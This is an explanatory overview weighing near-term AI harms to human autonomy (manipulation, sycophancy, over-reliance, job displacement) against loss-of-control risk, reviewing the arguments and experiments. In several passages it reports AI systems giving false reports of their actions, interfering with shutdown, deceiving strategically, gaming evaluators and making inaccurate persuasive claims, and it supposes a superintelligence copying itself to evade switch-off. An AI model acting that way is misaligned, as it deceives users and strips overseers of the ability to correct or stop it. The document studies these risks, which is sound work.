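# Near-term AI harms to human autonomy compared with loss of control

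## What autonomy and loss of control mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer questions, give advice and do paid work on a very large scale. Some researchers worry most about how this already affects people's ability to run their own lives, because chatbots can manipulate their users, people can come to depend on them, and employers can replace workers with AI. Other researchers worry most about loss of control, which covers scenarios in which AI systems act in ways that nobody can correct or stop.

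The disagreement is some years old, but it became much more visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount in *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) that other researchers working on the social risks of AI objected that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and passed over harms the industry was already causing. Bristow and colleagues think the usual picture of two opposed camps is a caricature, since many people hold some views from each. Part of the disagreement also arises because the parties use "control", "safety" and "near-term" in different senses.

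### Autonomy and its parts

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. It has two parts, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and not the product of manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both depend on competence, which covers understanding, planning and self-regulation. A person will struggle to judge whether she really endorses a decision if she can't follow the considerations for and against it, and will struggle to carry it out if she can't plan.

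Under the definition, advice is not harmful in itself, whether it comes from a friend or a machine. For example, if a woman asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job, it might explain her notice period, help her work out how long her savings would last and ask what she wants from the next five years. That would probably increase her autonomy.

Now imagine that she describes a quarrel with her manager and the chatbot replies, warmly and at length, that the manager is persecuting her. She resigns the next day. Nobody forced her, and she did what she had decided to do, but her motive came from flattery and a one-sided story, which makes this a failure of authenticity. Bengio and colleagues contrast manipulation, which changes what people believe or do without their full awareness or understanding, with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments that people can endorse for themselves.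 They add that researchers dispute where the line runs. This can happen without the developer intending it, because models tend to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. This tendency, called sycophancy, can distort a decision as much as deliberate manipulation could. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, use the term situational disempowerment for cases where a person's beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values.

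Even honest, sound advice can harm a person's competence over time. If the same woman has taken every hard decision of the past two years to the chatbot, she has had little practice in weighing such decisions herself, and she may not notice when an answer leaves out her pension. Psychologists call handing mental work to a tool cognitive offloading. It often saves effort and does little harm, but it can become over-reliance, which means trusting or using a system more than its reliability, or the person's own interests, would justify. A common form of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. Because authenticity and agency both depend on competence, losing competence can weaken them too.

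Displacement, the loss of work or of a route into work because AI does the tasks, affects another part of autonomy. The woman may know her own mind and reason well, but if employers in her occupation now use AI for most of what she does, she may have no other job to go to. Her choice is authentic and competent, but she lacks agency because she cannot act on it. Bengio and colleagues discuss labour markets separately from autonomy and do not spell out why job loss would harm autonomy. Their glossary comes close, however, because it defines human autonomy as including "meaningful options available to influence one's circumstances", and for most adults paid work is a large source of such options.

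The harms match the parts of autonomy only approximately. A sycophantic answer that contains a factual error weakens the woman's understanding and distorts her motives. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can affect both her self-regulation and what she comes to want.

### Misalignment and active loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. In *active* loss of control, the systems themselves undermine control, for example by giving false reports of what they have done or interfering with attempts to shut them down. Bengio and colleagues say this requires that the systems have the necessary capabilities, that they have a propensity to use them harmfully, and that people deploy them somewhere that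 gives them the opportunity. An AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, has far more opportunities than a customer-service chatbot if its operator has given it access to a cloud computing account.

Someone could deliberately instruct a system to escape control, but the more common worry is misalignment, an AI system's tendency to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding some outputs over others, and this can go wrong in at least two ways. In goal misspecification, developers reward a poor proxy for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that an answer was right without making the answers right more often. In goal misgeneralisation, developers reward the right thing but the model learns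 the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither failure requires malice or consciousness. Whether a system is misaligned also depends on whose intentions are the standard. A companion chatbot that keeps lonely people talking until three in the morning might be doing just what its developer wanted and still be misaligned with its users' interests.

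Alignment and control are separate properties. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system that robustly pursues its developers' aims will stay controllable, but that developers might also keep control of a misaligned system if their safety measures are good enough. Evidence of misalignment is therefore relevant to loss of control, but it is not evidence that developers have lost control.

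Sources differ on how much must go wrong before the term applies. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, workable definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That is a lower bar than the one Bengio and colleagues set, since people might lose this ability and recover it a day later. Uuk and colleagues also report a scheme by Charlotte Stix and others that grades events by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. It runs from "deviation", where both are low, through bounded loss of control, which is severe but can be interrupted, to strict loss of control, which is severe and persistent. Two people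 can easily disagree about whether loss of control has "already happened" if one means a deviation and the other means strict loss of control.

### Passive loss of control and its overlap with dependence

In *passive* loss of control, people stop exercising real control because they have come to rely on AI to make decisions and run institutions. This can happen even if no AI system resists human control. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two ways it could occur. People may delegate important decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque for meaningful oversight. They may also give up oversight that is still possible, because they trust the system and nobody requires them to check it.

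The second route is dependence at the scale of an organisation. The 2025 report bases this concern partly on research into automation bias, which Bengio and colleagues also treat as a threat to individual autonomy. A clerk who approves whatever the software recommends is losing some of her own competence, and if everyone in the office does the same, the office has lost control of its decisions, even if its rules still require a human signature. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites documented cases from active conflicts in which officers approved the output of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified the target. It is hard to say that humans were in control in these cases, although they were present at every step.

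Passive loss of control can result from competitive pressure as well as dependence. Competition can push a company or an army to delegate more than its staff think wise, even though those staff may be able to judge for themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes this process as a series of small decisions that seem sensible because each saves time or money, until going back would be too costly. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis extends this idea to the economy, culture and the state.

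Some writers would remove the boundary between autonomy and control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, criticize the literature for discussing loss of control without defining control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is very close to the definition of autonomy above. On their account, individuals and groups can lose degrees of control to AI far below superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability), and a human can lose control without an AI system gaining it. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) starts from autonomy and goes further, arguing that losing it is itself an existential risk because it would reduce people to something like servitude.

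These proposals show that the two problems are related, but they do little to settle which work should come first. Making a model less flattering and making an agent easier to shut down are different jobs, often for different people, even if both protect "control" in the broad sense. Most of the literature uses "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean losing control over AI systems. Even with this narrower meaning, risks are hard to classify. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and lists "overreliance and unsafe use" separately from "loss of human agency and autonomy". The second category includes humans delegating key decisions to AI, which is much the same as what others call passive loss of control.

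### Why "near-term" and "speculative" mislead

People often call the harms to autonomy "near-term" and loss of control "long-term" or "speculative". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that such labels combine four things that can vary separately: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme they are. A decline in reasoning skills among people who grow up with chatbots fits neither group, because it would come from present technology, but its main effects might appear decades from now, and nobody can yet say how large they would be. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two-way split had led researchers to neglect such questions about the lasting effects of current systems.

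The labels also imply judgements. Bristow and colleagues note that "near-term" can make people who study present harms sound short-sighted, even though problems such as discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future. They add that "long-term" flatters people who describe themselves that way and may be wrong about the timing.

Present harms to autonomy are not well measured. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for human-AI interaction, little access to records of real conversations and few studies that follow users over long periods. For manipulation, there is good experimental evidence that AI can change people's beliefs, but much less evidence about how often it does so harmfully outside the laboratory. We can reasonably be confident that some of these harms exist, but their size is quite uncertain.

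There is now some empirical evidence on active loss of control. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 empirical studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in systems available up to mid-2025. They judged the overall case "weakly plausible", a grade that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They graded only one property, autonomous replication, as "speculative"; the two available studies of it pointed in opposite directions. The main weakness of the evidence was that most of it came from artificial settings. Uuk and colleagues add that these systems are now one generation behind the most capable ones, and that several of the properties show an upward trend. None of this evidence shows a loss of control that people could not reverse, and that severe form is still a forecast.

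### Four meanings of priority

The question of priority is whether a little more money, research effort, regulation or public attention should go to reducing manipulation, dependence and displacement before it goes to reducing the chance of loss of control. There is no reason to expect the same answer for each of these scarce resources.

The conflict is clearest over money, at least within a fixed budget, because a grant for one project cannot pay for another. Bristow and colleagues report that critics of the focus on extinction see it as drawing funds away from existing harms. Some on the other side deny that the imbalance exists, and the two sides also disagree about how fixed total funding is.

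Where further research is most useful depends more on what others have left undone. According to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, researchers studying loss of control had given the most attention to unintended active scenarios and particularly little to passive ones. Uuk and colleagues also left passive scenarios out of their assessment. A researcher could therefore believe that a rogue system would be the worst outcome and still do more good by studying over-reliance. Some research is relevant to both autonomy and loss of control. For example, testing how well a model persuades people provides evidence about manipulation, and persuasion is also one of the eight properties that Uuk and colleagues link to loss of control.

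California's Senate Bill 53 already lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report, and the non-binding EU Code of Practice names it as one of four systemic risks to assess and mitigate. A legislature can regulate several risks at once, but enforcement staff are limited. Uuk and colleagues advise regulators neither to dismiss loss of control nor to take resources away from risks with stronger evidence. They also warn against demanding equally mature evidence for every risk, because a risk with a complicated causal path tends to look less well supported than a simple one of similar size.

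The critics of the 2023 letter complained mainly about public attention, which is the hardest of the four to measure. Expert concern gives a rough idea of how much a ranking depends on the question asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts about 24 risks. Over-reliance and unsafe use came eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth when experts rated the severity of risks within their own expertise. Assuming that governments and companies took pragmatic precautions, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 11% for inequality and unemployment and 9% for AI misalignment. However, "catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a labour-market shock could cause losses that large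 without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They also suggest that the experts' worries may include things the severity scale does not fully capture, and a gradual loss of self-rule could well be one of them.

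## The arguments for putting present harms first, and the replies

On 30 May 2023, two months after the open letter on pausing AI development, many of the field's leading figures signed a one-sentence statement that the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as the same kind of priority as preventing pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

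The next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked why the signatories had singled out extinction, and argued that the company heads among them should shut down their data centres if they believed existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone. In August, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna named wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat (*AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Scientific American).

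The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) replied that AI carries many real risks and that constant attention to the end of the world had made matters worse. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) complained that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while executives grow very rich.

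Much of this criticism focuses more on discrimination, surveillance or the environment than on human autonomy. The arguments have the same form for any present harm, so they also apply to manipulation, dependence and displacement, although evidence about one harm may not apply to another.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collected the most common arguments from newspapers, blogs and interviews and reconstructed them as premises and conclusions. No single critic necessarily holds any of these reconstructed arguments in full. Swoboda and colleagues use "existential risk" mainly to mean human extinction, which is narrower than loss of control. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter.

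### The distraction argument

On this reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write bills about AI that does not exist yet. The second premise is that anything with these effects draws attention away from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

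Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* is probably the best-known version of this argument. Swoboda and colleagues also cite the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, also from 2023, gives the clearest account of how the distraction would work. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to focus on one subject. Rules for one risk can even hinder work on another. For example, limits on releasing AI models openly might make it harder for an uncontrollable system to emerge, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

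Swoboda and colleagues find little support for most of the first premise. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the funding and the alarm. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. California has since enacted Senate Bill 53, which covers loss of control, but it had already acted on deepfakes.

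They concede that some conflict is real. A developer worried about bias may want to spend money cleaning the training data, which on some views of existential risk would do nothing to reduce that risk.

However, this reply mostly shows that attention to present harms survived. A critic could accept that and still say present harms would have received more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. Examples of bills that passed cannot settle this, because they don't show what would have happened otherwise.

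### Laws, searches and money

Government actions in 2023 offer limited and mixed evidence on whether attention to extinction distracts from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October when extinction was prominent in the news, dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, by contrast, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias or job losses, but that existing national and international processes were better suited to dealing with them.

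Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics grew or held steady in this period. The analysis used Google searches from January 2022 onwards and a simple causal model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. For most topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright, and with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The model assumes that no hidden factor drives both kinds of search, which is unlikely. People also search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI.

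Funding for work on present harms did not collapse either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in its 2021 grant. That November, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, foundations take months to decide on grants, so these figures are weak evidence about any slower shift in priorities, and they don't cover what has happened since 2023.

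### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on members of the public. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent.

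Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years (in the second and third studies) and the size of their impact. As expected, the headlines about existential risk raised AI's perceived capability to cause it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right, these headlines should also have lowered the ratings of immediate harms. The table gives their effects on those ratings, with p-values adjusted for multiple tests.

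| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | not measured | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 10 | not measured | not measured | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1 to 10 | not measured | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
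| Impact if they occur, 1 to 10 | not measured | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only one of the seven estimates suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, by 0.42 points out of ten, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect did not reappear in the larger third study. People in that study also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

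The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Hoes and Gilardi say in the text that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, so a small effect is still possible. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

A larger problem is that the experiment measured opinion after a single set of headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could be very worried about all of them, whereas a minister with time for one bill or a foundation with one grant left has to choose. The study is good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't make people dismiss job losses or bias, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect on budgets or laws.

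A message test from October 2025 did force people to choose. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 people in the United States. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth.

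This method gives only relative scores, so a message in last place might still persuade some people. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about a theme. The average for mental health, for example, was low mainly because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. What people say would move them also differs from what they do. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

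Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, and they are themselves worried about extinction. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they hope public pressure over these will produce testing requirements, audits and liability rules that also help against catastrophe. They admit the pressure might produce only age limits on chatbots. Their result shows which messages work and doesn't rank the risks, but it makes the distraction argument look less plausible as an account of public opinion. Ordinary voters seem less interested in extinction than in nearer harms, and if concern about extinction crowds anything out, that probably happens among funders, officials and researchers.

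### The charge that extinction talk serves AI companies

Some critics also question the motives behind warnings about loss of control. They argue that when a company says its product could end humanity, it implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. People who believe this are more likely to invest in the product, buy it or accept the company's advice on how to regulate it. These critics conclude that we should discount the warnings because they are good for business.

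In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who predict extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and demands unprecedented investment. Serazio makes much the same case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Horgan's *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* summarises a 2025 book by Bender and Hanna, which argues that predictions of doom cast the makers of AI as the heroes who must save us from it.

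Bristow and colleagues list several further benefits to companies. Heavy regulation can shut out smaller competitors, talk of world-changing technology helps with recruitment, and debating extinction can draw attention away from copyright and surveillance. They also point out that academics with nothing to gain can promote these interests without meaning to.

In at least one documented case, a company made its model sound more alarming than the facts warranted. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a "system card", a document describing the model's training and failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the card included a frightening story about the model's behaviour but left out the human prompts and interventions. The magazine suggests that such stories are excellent advertising.

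Alexander (2026) gives the fullest recent reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, and thinks the charge is plainly false. The company leaders behind today's warnings were voicing them before they ran AI firms, and many did so before they had any job in AI. Experts without ties to the companies are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted society to give safety research more priority. Alexander also thinks it would be a very stupid plot. Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that a company that frightens the public and politicians is likely to end up with more regulation.

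Alexander makes a good case that the warnings are sincere, but sincere warnings can still help the companies by attracting investors, so Bristow and colleagues' point holds. The survey is not decisive either. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in AI makes people less reliable judges of it, and academics who have built careers in the field may also be inclined to think it momentous.

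Commercial interest can also favour the opposite message, as Clegg's use of the distraction argument while at Meta suggests. A company's interest in a claim is a reason to look for evidence from people without that interest, but it is not evidence that the claim is false or of how large the risk is.

### The argument from human frailty

Another argument accepts that AI could be very dangerous but locates the danger in people. In the comments that Swoboda and colleagues collected, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey blames "the natural stupidity of believing the hype", and others expect disaster to come from malicious users, bad decisions or the slow worsening of existing problems. The argument runs:

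1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, such as recklessness, lack of foresight, malice or weak regulation.
2. We can therefore reduce the risk by reducing those frailties.
3. We have good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios in which a highly capable AI takes over.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. Even if every route to catastrophe depends on some human failing, we would still need to know which failings matter most, and studying takeover scenarios may be the way to find out.

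Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that human frailty is always necessary. Suppose several research groups, working separately, each publish something harmless, and the results turn out to be dangerous in combination, though no individual was reckless. A defender can answer that the failure to coordinate was itself a human frailty, but on that definition every technological accident results from frailty, and the first premise no longer helps us decide what to do.

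In practice, people may also be unable to overcome these limitations well enough or soon enough. Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading AI scientists, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. This is worrying if safety depends on good judgement.

The argument applies much better to passive loss of control than to a system that hides what it is doing from careful people. If office staff have stopped checking their software's recommendations, the obvious remedies are training, time to check and a duty to do so, and people can see this without a theory of superintelligence.

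### The checkpoints argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker has put this argument briefly, saying that if a doomsday computer would be a threat, we shouldn't build one. In the longer version, a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several distinct points, and people could intervene at each of them and so prevent the catastrophe.

Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for energy, chips and data centres, so a system that destroyed humanity would destroy its own support. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, from mining to chip factories, and they expected robotics to advance much more slowly than software. AI could kill on a large scale if governments gave it control of weapons, but governments could refuse. It might instead manipulate people into helping it, but the researchers think the best defence is to tackle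 the manipulation and scams that AI already makes possible. They conclude that we would know in advance if the risk of extinction was becoming credible, so it need not be a global priority yet.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these checkpoints would fail once a superintelligence existed. It could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. This follows fairly easily from the meaning of "superintelligence". The reply is weaker for a system that is dangerous but has real limitations, because people might well be able to stop it.

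They think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is a more promising checkpoint, but it requires developers to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. Models have sometimes gained new abilities without warning, and researchers still understand poorly how they work internally. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down what they find. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the 2023 letter asked for. By October 2026, however, the companies themselves were suggesting that they coordinate to slow AI progress, as Alexander notes. That makes an agreement easier to imagine, but they would still have to do much more to create a working checkpoint.

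The checkpoints argument is right that catastrophe is not inevitable. However, an opportunity to intervene is useful only if somebody is watching for it, knows what to look for and has the authority to act. Much of the work on loss of control is building that capacity, so the checkpoints argument is a reason to fund some of this work before the danger is obvious.

### AlgorithmWatch's moderate position

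AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated systems, made a more careful case in 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Müller and Spielkamp say the organisation takes long-term risks seriously. But they object to centring the debate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical systems with general cognitive abilities, while highly capable models already need governing.

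AlgorithmWatch argues that priorities should come from rights, democratic participation and evidence about actual effects. One of its premises is that much discussion treats AGI as something that will simply arrive, so the question becomes how to align it and citizens lose the chance to ask whether they want it at all. Another is that the organisations concerned with long-term risk have outsized resources, and it cites $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research focused on alignment. It also objects to calculations in which a small chance of extinction outweighs every present harm. AlgorithmWatch itself develops assessments of AI's impact on fundamental rights, tests chatbots for election misinformation and investigates the conditions of the workers who train AI.

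Müller and Spielkamp are among the few critics who apply the argument directly to autonomy. They say that researchers may neglect emotional manipulation when existential risk takes up a large share of alignment funding. They also suggest that this would suit companies, because a rule against manipulative design would affect profits now, whereas a superintelligence would either stay under control and leave profits unharmed or escape and make profits irrelevant.

 

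A large sum for one kind of research shows an imbalance, but the money might otherwise have gone to reducing the risks from pandemics or nuclear weapons, not to protecting chatbot users. Some alignment research is also relevant to manipulation, and even Richards and colleagues expect immediate benefits from work on detecting manipulative behaviour that emerges without anyone intending it. The complaint about inevitability is fair to some company leaders, but less fair to people who signed a letter asking the laboratories to stop, since they evidently thought stopping was possible.

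A reasonable worry about method remains. Müller and Spielkamp suspect that analysts favour risks with short causal paths that are easy to model. Their example of a longer path is rights violations that erode democracy until a society can no longer coordinate against any serious threat. They accept that showing how common this bias is would take empirical research.

### The complaint in reverse

Bristow and colleagues report that people who worry most about loss of control, in turn, fear that working only on present harms would be like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*, and that they are irritated by critics who answer them with words like "fearmongering".

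The philosopher Huw Price turned this into an argument about risk management. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), he argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Wrongly dismissing a danger to everyone alive would do enormous harm, so those who want to set it aside have to meet a very high standard of proof. Price thinks the *Nature* editorial did not come close to meeting that standard, and calls its dismissiveness "little short of reckless".

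Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effect of cold on its seals. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the rate at about one in 100. For a technology that could endanger the whole species, Price proposes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit.

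One objection is that the engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has built the system that AI researchers are warning about. Price accepts that expertise is less clear-cut in the AI case, but replies that risk managers often have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, and that experts' probabilities for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

This is a strong argument against ignoring loss of control, but it does not justify giving it most of the money. A low bar for taking a risk seriously does not determine how much to spend on it, and Price recommends working on both kinds of risk together. Price also does not show that concern about present harms leads people to neglect catastrophe. Supporting that claim would require the same kind of evidence about budgets, laws and researchers' time that the distraction argument still lacks.

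## Manipulation: how AI changes beliefs and choices

The case for putting present harms first depends partly on how large those harms are. For manipulation, the best evidence comes from randomised experiments in which some people interact with an AI system instructed to change their minds and others do not. These experiments measure persuasion, and it is often unclear how much of that persuasion is manipulation.

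### Where persuasion ends

Manipulation, unlike rational persuasion, bypasses a person's judgement or exploits weaknesses in it. A car dealer who explains why a car is worth the price is persuading the customer, while one who invents a rival buyer to hurry the customer is manipulating them.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. They accept that it can cost people money, but think the deeper harm is to autonomy. Secrecy matters because people can't take into account an influence they haven't noticed, so their decision is less their own.

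Other philosophers doubt that manipulation has to be hidden. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are usually obvious to the target, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) treats them as a problem for that view. One reply is that only the manipulator's real intention has to be hidden.

A speaker can also manipulate people by selecting and presenting true information in certain ways. Some evidence suggests that patients are more willing to have an operation if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. Defenders of deliberate framing point out that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. The encyclopedia's reply is that passengers on a packed train can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival out of the door so that he misses a job interview. Similarly, an operator isn't entitled to choose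 which facts a chatbot puts first in order to steer people just because the chatbot has to put some facts first.

These distinctions are hard to draw in an experiment. Researchers usually measure how much a person's rating changes, and a good argument can change it as much as a trick can. A chatbot that offers twenty true facts and five false ones is both giving reasons and deceiving. On a question such as immigration, there is also no agreed right answer to show whether someone ended up worse off. Researchers can't let a chatbot do real damage, so to study harmful influence, they tend to use invented choices and tell participants the truth afterwards.

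### The volume of claims

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk about politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average. The researchers told the model to use one of eight strategies. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points compared with a control group. Telling it only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points.

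The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across conditions.

Most of the claims were accurate (81%), but the conditions that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When told to use facts, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccurate claims may be a by-product of making models more persuasive, since telling another model to make information up increased its inaccurate claims but not its persuasiveness.

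If persuasion depends on volume, a machine that writes almost instantly should be more persuasive than even very skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on the 100-point scale, and how much further AI moved it.

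| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small and not statistically significant, and they still lost by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers slowed the AI down and made it write short messages, as the debaters did. This cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

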